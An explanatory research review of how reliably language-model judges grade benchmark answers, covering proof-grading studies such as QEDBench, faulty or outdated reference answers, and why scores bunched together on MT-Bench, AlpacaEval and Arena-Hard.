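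Giving GPT-5 a correct solution did not fix the problem, and neither did taking the majority of five verdicts. Voting removes random errors, but Ameur and colleagues' result implies that it makes a wrong verdict more likely on any proof the judge misjudges more than half the time. The way the researchers produced the proofs may also have made the flaws harder to spot. Their methods generate many attempts and use GPT-OSS to pick those that look best, so the remaining errors tend to be ones a language model has already missed.

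### QEDBench

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) tested judges on a much larger set of proofs. Five models attempted 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics problems in ten subjects, from analysis to graph theory, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the results. Where possible, two experts graded each problem's proofs, and a third settled disagreements. The experts scored each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and 0.9 or more counted as a pass. They were told to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever method it used.

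Seven judges then graded the same proofs. The experts' average score was 0.795. GPT-5.2 Pro came closest, with 0.830, followed by Gemini 3.0 Pro with 0.855, Qwen 2.5 Max with 0.878 and Llama 4 Maverick with 0.901. The gaps were much larger in some subjects. In combinatorics, Llama's scores were 0.36 too high and Qwen's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, Grok 4's scores were 0.15 too low and DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 too low, apparently because both models penalised proofs for leaving out standard steps that the experts took for granted.

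The table shows the judges' pass-or-fail verdicts compared with the experts', as percentages.

| Judge | Good proofs accepted (*p*) | Flawed proofs rejected (*q*) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 89.0 | 65.6 | 81.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.9 | 64.9 | 77.9 |
| Grok 4 | 89.9 | 60.6 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 92.3 | 58.9 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.1 | 58.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 93.7 | 40.5 | 76.9 |
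| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.6 | 27.9 | 74.9 |

Even the strictest judge accepted about a third of the flawed proofs. Agreement reflects little of the difference between judges. Llama rejected less than half as many flawed proofs as GPT-5.2 Pro, but its agreement was only 7 points lower.

These judges used a rubric that penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them, while the experts graded only for correctness. The judges may therefore have rejected some good proofs because of the rubric, not because they misjudged correctness. With the experts' rubric, the judges were slightly more lenient. GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0 per cent of flawed proofs, up from 34.4 per cent, and Llama accepted 74.8 per cent, up from 72.1 per cent. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that clearer instructions do little to change how a judge grades.

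Under that rubric, DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', at 72.2 per cent against 67.7, because the good proofs it rejected partly offset the flawed ones it passed. In every 100 proofs, it rejected about 9 of the 68 good ones and passed about 13 of the 32 flawed ones.

Newer judges do not always catch more errors. GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all date from late 2025. DeepSeek-V3 is older, yet it rejected flawed proofs about as often as GPT-5.2 Pro and more often than the other two. GPT-5.2 Pro accepted more correct proofs than DeepSeek-V3 did. Judges released since then may well do better.

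A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies proofs written in a formal language, would make the checking mechanical again. Gonzalez and colleagues considered using Lean, but a model can give a valid formal proof of a statement that is weaker than the one in the question, or different from it, and it takes an expert to notice. They also found that models of the time struggled to write Lean proofs at this level.

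### Noticing an error and giving credit anyway

The judges were sometimes lenient toward errors they had apparently noticed. One problem asked for a function that belongs to $L^p$ but to no other $L^q$. (A function belongs to $L^p$ if the *p*th power of its absolute value has a finite integral.) The model's function did not meet this requirement for any *q* below *p*. GPT-5.2 Pro, as judge, explained this correctly and called the issue fundamental, but still gave the proof 0.5 because the proof had established part of the result.

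Giving half marks for half a result can be defended, but other grades are harder to defend. When a model's connection failed, the "proof" was sometimes the question followed by an error message. Experts gave these 0, while GPT-5.2 Pro gave some of them 0.25 or 0.5. In one case, the stated reasons for the credit were formatting and including the problem.

The researchers collected these explanations in a second call, after the judge had already returned a score and nothing else. The judge may therefore not have identified the flaw until it was asked to justify a score it could no longer change. However, Gonzalez and colleagues also looked at runs in which the judge could write its analysis before deciding. They report that judges frequently described serious flaws there too and still gave a pass or an overly generous score, but they give no figure for how often this happened.

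Such partial credit raises an average score, but it raises a pass rate only if the credit reaches 0.9. The effect of this leniency on a benchmark result therefore depends on which measure is used.

### Valid proofs that look wrong

Judges also reject good work, but their average grades can still track experts' averages closely. Luong and colleagues built ProofAutoGrader, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem, a model's proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. They compared its grades with experts' on 840 solutions by 14 models to 60 olympiad-style problems. The correlation between the models' average grades from the judge and from the experts was 0.96 on the easier half of the problems and 0.93 on the harder half.

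The judge was less reliable on individual solutions. It sometimes missed a major logical error or marked down a correct but unconventional proof. The most common disagreements were less serious, between "incorrect" and "partial", which are worth 0 and 1 points out of 7. Because of these weaknesses, the researchers used human grades for all their main results on proofs.

Averages can correlate highly even when many individual grades are wrong. Mistakes partly cancel over 30 problems, and the models differed so much in ability that even a rough grader would have put most of them in the right order. A judge that gave every solution one point too many would still have a perfect correlation. In a separate test, models had to sort 1,000 individual proofs into four grades without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the experts' grade 54 per cent of the time, compared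 with about 25 per cent for guessing.

*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), a set of graph theory problems, provides a small example of errors in both directions. The researchers had five models attempt 11 graduate-level proofs, first with a plain prompt and then with an instruction to reason step by step. Three experts and GPT-4o graded the answers. The researchers chose GPT-4o over the newer GPT-5 because GPT-5 was one of the models being tested.

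With the plain prompt, GPT-4o gave Mistral Large 3 a score of 27 per cent, while the experts' average was 12. With the step-by-step prompt, it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0 per cent and the experts gave it 18. Gemini's step-by-step answers averaged 7,611 words, compared with 310 for GPT-5's, and the experts also had trouble finding the argument in them. For GPT-5, the strongest model, the judge and the experts nearly agreed on the plain prompt, at 82 and 81 per cent. The test is so small that one proof is worth 9 points, so the individual gaps mean little, but on the step-by-step answers GPT-4o ranked Mistral above Gemini and the experts ranked them in the opposite order.

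The experts did not always agree. Nader and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.68 between pairs of experts on the plain-prompt answers and 0.50 between the experts and GPT-4o. People as well as judges are at particular risk of misgrading unfamiliar proofs, and Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have undercounted valid ones. If so, some of the errors counted against a judge are really the experts' mistakes in the true score.

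### Fluent errors and opposite distortions

A weak model's errors are usually easy to see. It may contradict itself, stop halfway or misuse a term, and a judge can reject its work without following the mathematics. As models improve, these signs disappear. Their wrong proofs have the same layout and confident tone as their right ones, and the only defect may be an unstated assumption. In one QEDBench graph theory problem, some proofs never said that the graph had to be connected. An expert gave one such proof 0.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0.9 and praised its structure.

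Surface features can predict correctness surprisingly well when the proofs come from models of mixed ability. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a simple rule on a well-known set of graded proofs. It marked a proof wrong if the problem contained the word "triangle", right if the text contained a row of three hyphens, and wrong otherwise. The rule was 65 per cent accurate, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often got geometry wrong, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which were right more often, tended to separate sections with hyphens. A judge that has learned to rely on such features will do well on this kind of test but fail once every model writes in the same polished style.

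QEDBench provides some direct evidence that judges respond to appearance. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical notation, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency, so the weakness is avoidable.

Stronger models also seem to make errors that are harder to catch. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt JudgeBench with answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o, all five judges they tested did worse. Claude's own score fell from 64.3 to 44.8 per cent, perhaps because a model tends to miss the kinds of errors it makes. However, the new set used different questions, which may have been harder.

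When a judge accepts flawed work, it mostly raises the scores of weak models, and when it rejects valid but unfamiliar work, it mostly lowers the scores of strong ones, so both errors narrow the measured gap between them. A judge with DeepSeek-V3's error rates under the experts' rubric would give a score of 54 to a model that truly proved 30 per cent of the problems and 85 to one that proved 95 per cent, shrinking a true gap of 65 points to 31.

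As models improve, their errors could become more convincing, which would lower *q* and raise scores. Their proofs could also become more original, which would lower *p* and reduce scores, especially for a model that finds methods the judge has never seen. In QEDBench, the judges were still more lenient than the experts even with the best solver, Gemini 3.0 Pro, giving its proofs an average of 0.957 compared with the experts' 0.91.

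## How much does a reference answer help, and what if it is wrong or out of date?

A judge with a reference answer only has to check for a match, so even a weak judge can be useful if the reference is right. But a judge that follows a wrong reference will mark correct answers as errors.

### Extracting, comparing and deciding

Humanity's Last Exam uses a typical grading procedure. The judge receives the question, the model's response and the reference answer. It copies out the final answer from the response, explains whether it is equivalent to the reference, and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) borrowed this procedure for olympiad mathematics.

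Extraction goes wrong if the judge picks up an intermediate result or leaves out something important. One problem asked for a proof or disproof of a claim about circles. GPT-5 wrote that the claim was true and proved it, but an older judge extracted only the word "True" and rejected it because the reference answer was "Proven: such a circle S exists."

The comparison fails if the reference is faulty, or if the judge relies on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

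The last step, deciding whether two answers are equivalent, is hard when both are correct but look different. For a problem about water in a conical flask, the reference gave the height as 1/2 + √93/6 and the model gave (3 + √93)/6. The older judge marked the model's answer wrong, although the two numbers are equal. Programs that match formulas can do much worse. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed every attempt. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where a program compares the answers, the program had rejected correct answers on 88 of 130 such questions. On UGPhysics, which also uses a judge, this happened on 3 of 22.

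Even with a sound reference, judges tend to be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, human graders accepted 72.0 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, while a judge given the official answers accepted 62.1 per cent. The judge rejected 15 per cent of the good answers (*p* = 0.85) but accepted only 3 per cent of the bad ones (*q* = 0.97). For instance, it would reject a correct answer that was less specific than the reference.

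### Good references for weak judges

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much reference answers help. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or unclear. The researchers excluded the 14 per cent of responses on which the labellers reached no clear verdict.

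Five of the six models then served as judges. In one test, they saw one right and one wrong answer and had to pick the right one. They did this with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with an expert's. The table gives their agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly: no reference | Same questions: expert reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Same questions: its own answer | Same questions: expert reference |
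|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge was much worse on questions it could not answer itself. An expert reference recovered most of the loss. On the questions each model had failed, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with expert references, while GPT-4o, a far stronger model, scored 0.30 without a reference and 0.16 with its own wrong answers as references. The gap is large, though the comparison is not exact because the two models failed different questions.

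The reference has to be correct, but a person does not have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa for grading single answers was 0.69 with expert references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had checked. A wrong reference was worse than none, as average kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 when the researchers put a deliberate error into the expert's answer.

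GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's reference answers for mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were either wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

### Reference solutions for proofs

A proof has no short final answer to match, so a judge needs other guidance to grade it. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. Six language-model judges then graded the proofs with no extra material, a reference solution, a marking scheme that allocated points to steps, or both the solution and the scheme.

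Without a reference solution or marking scheme, OpenAI's o3 over-scored weak proofs, those worth 0 to 2 points, by 1.7 points on average. It also gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than it did when it had both. The lack of this material therefore narrowed the gap between its scores for weak and strong proofs.

A reference solution alone helped some judges much more than others. It cut o3's average over-scoring from 0.92 points to 0.48, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 2.58 to 2.45. A marking scheme alone brought DeepSeek-R1's down to 0.42. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. On one set of olympiad proofs, Gemini's average error was 2.32 points out of 7 with no reference and 2.27 with a similar reference solution. When Gemini first turned that solution into a rubric, the error fell to 1.49. Judges apparently can't tell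 from one correct proof how much credit an incomplete attempt deserves.

Some of the gain from marking schemes may come from judges dividing up the points as the experts did, rather than from detecting errors better. Ma's experts had graded with the same schemes that the judges received, and o3 was less accurate with a different scheme for the same problems.

### Two judges grade Omni-MATH-2

Omni-MATH contains 4,428 olympiad-level problems and comes with Omni-Judge, an inexpensive model its creators trained to compare answers with reference answers. Ballon and colleagues first cleaned the problems. A mathematician read them all twice, and the team edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for grading by final answer. Of the tagged problems, 115 asked for a proof, 54 asked for an estimate, 61 involved an image and 25 were unusable for other reasons, with some problems in more than one group.

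One tagged problem was to find the perimeter of "the figure shown", but there was no figure. GPT-5 replied that the figure was missing and requested it, but Omni-Judge marked the response wrong because the reference answer was 23. GPT-5 reported missing information on 28 of the image problems, and the researchers confirmed that it was right each time. Omni-Judge marked 27 of these responses wrong, and GPT-5 mini, a newer judge, marked all 28 wrong.

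Five models answered the 4,181 remaining problems, and both judges graded the same answers. The last column is the score from Omni-Judge minus the score from GPT-5 mini on the hardest quarter of the problems.

| Evaluated model | Score from Omni-Judge (%) | Score from GPT-5 mini (%) | Gap on hardest quarter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0 | 86.9 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 84.5 | +2.3 |
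| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 89.9 | −12.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5 | 83.0 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9 | 79.3 | −6.7 |

Changing the judge moved Gemini from third place to first. On the hardest problems, it shifted Gemini's score relative to Kimi's by almost 16 points. On the easiest quarter, the judges' scores were much closer, with Omni-Judge's 1.5 to 3.3 points lower for every model.

To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases the problem was faulty, 11 because the reference answer was wrong or incomplete and 3 because the question was ambiguous. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 per cent of the rest, usually because it treated two equal expressions as different.

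The audit probably missed most of the faulty references because it sampled only answers on which the two judges disagreed. When both judges follow a wrong reference, they agree. If 11 per cent of all 338 disagreements involved a bad reference, about 37 problems would be affected, or 0.9 per cent of the benchmark, but the true share could be much higher. Ballon and colleagues did not check the references systematically.

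### A correct answer that failed

One of the 11 bad references is for a problem from a US team selection test. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference lists four pairs: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3).

GPT-5 gave a more general answer. It found that the solutions are exactly the pairs for which

$$m^2 + n^2 = 5(mn - 1)$$

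and gave a rule for generating them. Start with 1 and 2, or with 1 and 3, then repeatedly multiply the latest number by 5 and subtract the one before it. The first choice gives 1, 2, 9, 43 and so on, and any two neighbours form a solution. For 2 and 9, *mn* − 1 is 17 and *m*² + *n*² is 85, which is 5 × 17. The reference had missed this pair and infinitely many others.

GPT-5 mini followed its instructions at every step. It extracted the answer correctly, found pairs in it, such as (2, 9), that were not in the reference, and marked it wrong. Omni-Judge marked the answer correct, but for a bad reason. It found the reference's four pairs among the model's solutions and treated the two answers as equivalent.

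Among the 14 faulty problems in the audit, GPT-5 mini gave the wrong verdict 9 times and Omni-Judge 5 times. These numbers are small, but they fit a broader pattern in which newer judges can be more likely to follow a bad reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the references in four sets of factual questions with wrong answers, then tested whether 13 judges would still grade by the reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed the original references 98.5 per cent of the time but randomly chosen replacements only 49.8 per cent of the time. GPT-5's rate fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 per cent.

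When GPT-4o doesn't follow the reference, it might occasionally mark a correct answer as correct even though the reference is wrong. But this would make grading worse whenever the reference is right and the judge is wrong, which is likely on questions too hard for the judge. A judge that follows the reference is generally safer, but its scores depend more heavily on the quality of the references.

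### Wrong, outdated and outclassed references

Some references are wrong from the start. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax benchmark whose creators used a program to calculate the reference answers. The program left out a rule that one amount could not fall below zero, and adding it changed 27 of the 300 references. Ansari and colleagues examined 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. The physicists blamed the question or the reference in 86 cases, the grading in 4 and the model in only 8. They also cite an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30 per cent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

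Other references were right when written but no longer are. A benchmark from 2023 gives China as the answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?", although India has since overtaken it. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked questions whose answers can change over time in five well-known benchmarks. In July 2025, between 24 and 64 per cent of the references for these questions were out of date, depending on the benchmark.

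A model with more recent knowledge may lose points when the reference answer is out of date. On time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but did not match the old reference 17 to 24 per cent of the time, compared with 9 to 15 per cent for the older Llama 2 7B. Release date does not explain everything, because the newer Llama models had rates similar to Llama 2's. The automated search that supplied the current facts was only about 90 per cent accurate. The effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller, because these rates cover only time-sensitive questions.

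A reference can also be less complete than the answer it grades. The four pairs of integers are an extreme case, since that list was wrong all along. But the error would not lower any model's score until one found the other solutions, and a weaker model that stopped at the same four pairs would get full marks.

Factual questions have a milder version of this problem, because a short list of accepted answers may leave out a correct one. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied answers from five systems that an earlier dataset had graded against such lists. They estimated that about 30 per cent of the answers marked incorrect were factually correct, while about 4 per cent of those marked correct were wrong. In their development tests, a judge with references wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted 5. Most of the wrong rejections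 involved incomplete lists.

Feng and colleagues built a grader that accepts an answer if it matches the reference and otherwise checks it against facts from Wikipedia. The grader searches for these facts using only the question, so the answer cannot influence what it finds. Compared with an ordinary judge that saw only the references, the grader reduced the average credit lost on correct answers from 19.8 to 8.2 per cent, but it raised the average credit given to wrong answers from 2.7 to 7.3 per cent. This method works for questions whose answers people can look up, but it would not have helped with the pairs of integers unless the full solution was online.

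In proof grading, a model can lose marks for taking a different route from the reference solution. When Ma and colleagues told o3, as the grader, to penalise any departure from the marking scheme, the scores it gave went from almost exactly right on average to 0.3 points too low. More flexible instructions let it give credit for valid alternatives.

### How 5 per cent faulty references cap a score

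If 5 per cent of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong and the judge compares answers with them perfectly, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 95 per cent.

More generally, let *f* be the share of faulty references and *c* the chance that a wrong answer to one of those questions matches the wrong reference. If the faults are equally common among the questions that the model gets right and wrong, then

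$$\text{measured score} = (1-f)\,b + f\,c\,(1-b)$$

The first term counts correct answers to questions with good references, and the second counts wrong answers that happen to match a faulty reference. The table uses *f* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.

| True score | Measured score | Answers marked wrong, per 100 | Correct answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57.0 | 43.0 | 3.0 |
| 90 | 85.5 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
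| 98 | 93.1 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Faulty references make little difference to a model with a true score of 60, since only 3 of its 43 apparent errors are correct answers marked wrong, but they account for about 70 per cent of the apparent errors of a model with a true score of 98.

Wrong answers that match a faulty reference can favour weaker models. If every wrong answer to a faulty question matched its reference (*c* = 1), the model with a true score of 60 would gain 2 points, but the one with a true score of 98 would gain only 0.1.

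The judge's own mistakes lower the maximum score further. When Gemini 2.5 Pro checked short olympiad answers for Luong and colleagues, it accepted 98.5 per cent of the correct ones. At that rate, with 5 per cent of references faulty, a perfect model would score about 93.6 per cent. Researchers who tested the judge only against the answer key would miss most of this 6.4-point loss, because the judge would appear to be right whenever it followed a faulty reference.

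A model could score above 95 by repeating the faulty answers, for instance if they were in its training data. GPT-5's answer to one unusable problem in Omni-MATH may be a sign of such leakage. The problem asks for the smallest positive integer that does not appear in any problem at a particular 2023 competition. Nobody could work this out without seeing the competition papers, but GPT-5 gave the reference answer, 22.

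### Benchmarks that corrected their answers

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI released a second version in June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

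Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, and removed another 7. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62 per cent on the original version. According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch AI found that all scores rose on the new version while the rankings stayed similar.

Humanity's Last Exam has also had a revision, *HLE-Verified* (2026), which separates faults in the questions, the final answers and the worked solutions. For the exam's physics questions, Ansari and colleagues simply dropped the faulty ones they found, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. But the physicists had reviewed only questions that this model had failed, so faulty questions on which its answer had matched the reference stayed in the set. If the model had scored zero on all 86 dropped questions, dropping them would by itself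 have raised its score to about 82 per cent.

The evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of solids and other condensed matter, is cleaner. The physicists reviewed every problem regardless of how the model had done, repaired 29 and removed only one, and the judge stayed the same. With the repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent, Anthropic's Fable 5 from 53.5 to 85.2, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 from 61.5 to 84.2. Kimi K3 went from 8 points ahead of Fable 5 to 1 point behind. Bad references account for only part of these changes, because some repairs clarified the question rather than correcting the reference.

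## Why did scores bunch together on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard?

MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard consist largely of open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post. These requests have no reference answer, so the judge model's standard of quality determines the score. On all three benchmarks, good models have been hard to tell apart.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
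|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 two-part questions | 805 instructions | 500 user queries |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Verdict | Rating from 1 to 10 | Probability that the model's answer is better | One of five labels, from much worse to much better |
| Baseline model | None | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4, March 2023 version |

Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions for each of MT-Bench's eight categories, which include roleplay, coding and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up. For instance, after writing a blog post about Hawaii, the model must rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

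AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing Alpaca, an early chat model. The judge sees the evaluated model's answer and the baseline's in random order and gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all 805 instructions.

LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, created Arena-Hard. According to LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the group sorted 200,000 queries from Chatbot Arena users into more than 4,000 topics. Language models then checked the queries against seven criteria, such as whether a query was specific or needed expert knowledge. LMSYS kept 250 topics whose queries met at least six criteria on average, and took two queries from each. The judge compares each answer with the baseline's in both orders, and a fitting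 program turns the 1,000 verdicts into a Bradley–Terry strength, then a win rate.

The early scores on all three benchmarks are now out of date. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software company's guide, reports that the official AlpacaEval leaderboard last changed on 27 December 2024 and has no leading models from 2025 or 2026. MT-Bench still appears in research papers, mostly to compare training methods. Arena-Hard has a second version, which SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* describes as having 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges.

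### Separability in April 2024

LMSYS compared the three benchmarks on 20 models. For each benchmark, it repeatedly resampled each model's existing verdicts and recalculated the model's score to get a 95 per cent interval. A benchmark's separability is the share of the 190 possible pairs of models whose intervals did not overlap.

| Benchmark | Pairs separated, of 190 | Separability (%) | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena (%) |
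|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 43 | 22.6 | 91.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 158 | 83.2 | 90.8 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 166 | 87.4 | 94.1 |

MT-Bench ranked the models in roughly the same order as Chatbot Arena's human voters. But in three quarters of the pairs, the two models' scores were too close, relative to their margins of error, to identify the better model with confidence.

These figures overstate how well all three benchmarks separate leading models, because the 20 models tested ranged from Vicuna 33B, a small open model, to GPT-4 Turbo, and leading models are much closer to one another. Separability also measures only how often a benchmark distinguishes two models with confidence, not whether it ranks them correctly. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as Arena-Hard's judge, separability fell only from 87.4 to 83.7 per cent, but the rank correlation with Chatbot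 Arena fell from 94 to 77.

### A ten-point scale used mostly at the top

MT-Bench's judge rates one answer at a time, out of 10. If it gives a good answer an 8 and a very good one a 9, it has little room left to score anything better.

The number of steps on the scale can't be the whole explanation, because Arena-Hard's judge has only five labels. Averaging also makes a coarse scale finer. If one model gets a 9 on 70 per cent of questions and another on 60 per cent, and both get an 8 on the rest, their averages are 8.7 and 8.6, a difference that is detectable with enough questions. Averages stop separating the models when the judge gives both a 9 nearly every time, but a judge that compares the two answers directly can still prefer one.

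Small differences between models are also hard to detect because ratings vary for many other reasons. When Anand's judges rated answers to MT-Bench questions from 0 to 5, differences between systems accounted for only 4.8 per cent of the variation, or 8.4 per cent when they used MT-Bench's own template.

### Questions that every model can answer

One MT-Bench question defines $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and asks for $f(2)$. The follow-up asks for a value of *x* at which $f(x) = 0$. Since $f(2) = 0$, the answer to the follow-up is 2. If every model gets both parts right, even a perfect judge will give them all the same mark.

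To test how much the choice of prompts matters, LMSYS took 50 prompts that met none of the seven criteria, 50 that met one, and so on up to all seven. GPT-4 Turbo then compared answers to these prompts by GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4's win rate rose as the prompts met more of the criteria, and two other pairs of models showed a similar trend.

Anand selected prompts more directly, by keeping those on which a judge had given different systems very different ratings. With six current judges, the highest reliability one judge could reach on these prompts was 0.929, slightly higher than on Arena-Hard. But ratings can also differ because of the judge's tastes, so this method may favour prompts that bring out those tastes as well as prompts that test ability.

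### A baseline that every new model beats

On a win-rate benchmark, scores bunch together near 100 per cent once every new model easily beats the baseline. The size of this effect can be measured with Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry strengths on a wider scale, with 100 Elo points equal to about 0.58 of strength. If a model wins a share *w* of its comparisons with the baseline, its odds of winning are *w*/(1 − *w*). A gain of *d* Elo points multiplies those odds by $10^{d/400}$, which is 1.78 for a gain of 100 points.

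A 100-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.78. That raises a 50 per cent win rate to 64 per cent, but a 95 per cent win rate only to 97 per cent.

| Win rate before (%) | Win rate after a 100-point Elo gain (%) | Rise in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64.0 | 14.0 |
| 80 | 87.7 | 7.7 |
| 90 | 94.1 | 4.1 |
| 95 | 97.1 | 2.1 |
| 99 | 99.4 | 0.4 |

Converting the win rates back into Elo points restores the true spacing between models but not the lost precision. Random error in the win rate shrinks near 100 per cent, but not enough to compensate for the compressed scores. Detecting a small gain in strength takes about five times as many prompts at a 95 per cent win rate as at 50 per cent.

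The first version of AlpacaEval had this problem almost from the start. Its baseline was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. The copy of the project's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* lists win rates of 95.3 per cent for GPT-4 and 88.4 per cent for Claude. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that 7-point gap means GPT-4 would beat Claude in 73 per cent of direct comparisons. No later model could score more than 4.7 points above GPT-4.

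AlpacaEval 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo both the baseline and the judge. GPT-4's win rate fell to 23.6 per cent, which left plenty of room for stronger models to score higher. But Alpaca 7B fell from 26.5 to 2.6 per cent, so the weak models now bunched together instead.

Top scores on Arena-Hard's first version rose toward the limit, as they had on AlpacaEval's. The top score was 82.6 in April 2024. By November, OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 92.0, according to the copy of the project page in Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*. The scoring method accounts for some of this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* converts the five labels to numbers from 0 to 1, and o1-mini's average is only 0.79. The judge could still have preferred o1-mini's answers more strongly, even though the published win rate was close to its limit.

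### Choosing a baseline for Arena-Hard v2.0

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the baseline matters. Five judges compared every pair among 22 models on all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. The researchers then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with one baseline, taking each of the 22 models as the baseline in turn.

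The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, from the middle of the ranking. It gave a rank correlation of 0.957 with the full set of comparisons, or about 5 of the 231 model pairs in the wrong order. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, gave 0.818, or about 21 pairs in the wrong order.

On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts reveal little about how the other models compare. With o3 as the baseline, two models got different verdicts on only 45 per cent of prompts on average, even when the researchers counted narrow and clear losses as different results. The best baseline by this measure was o3-mini, with 61 per cent.

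This greatly affects how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose one model beats another on 55 per cent of the prompts that separate them. A benchmark needs 617 such prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That means 1,012 prompts in total with o3-mini as the baseline and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750. That is enough to detect a 60 per cent win rate, which takes between 251 and 341 prompts in total.

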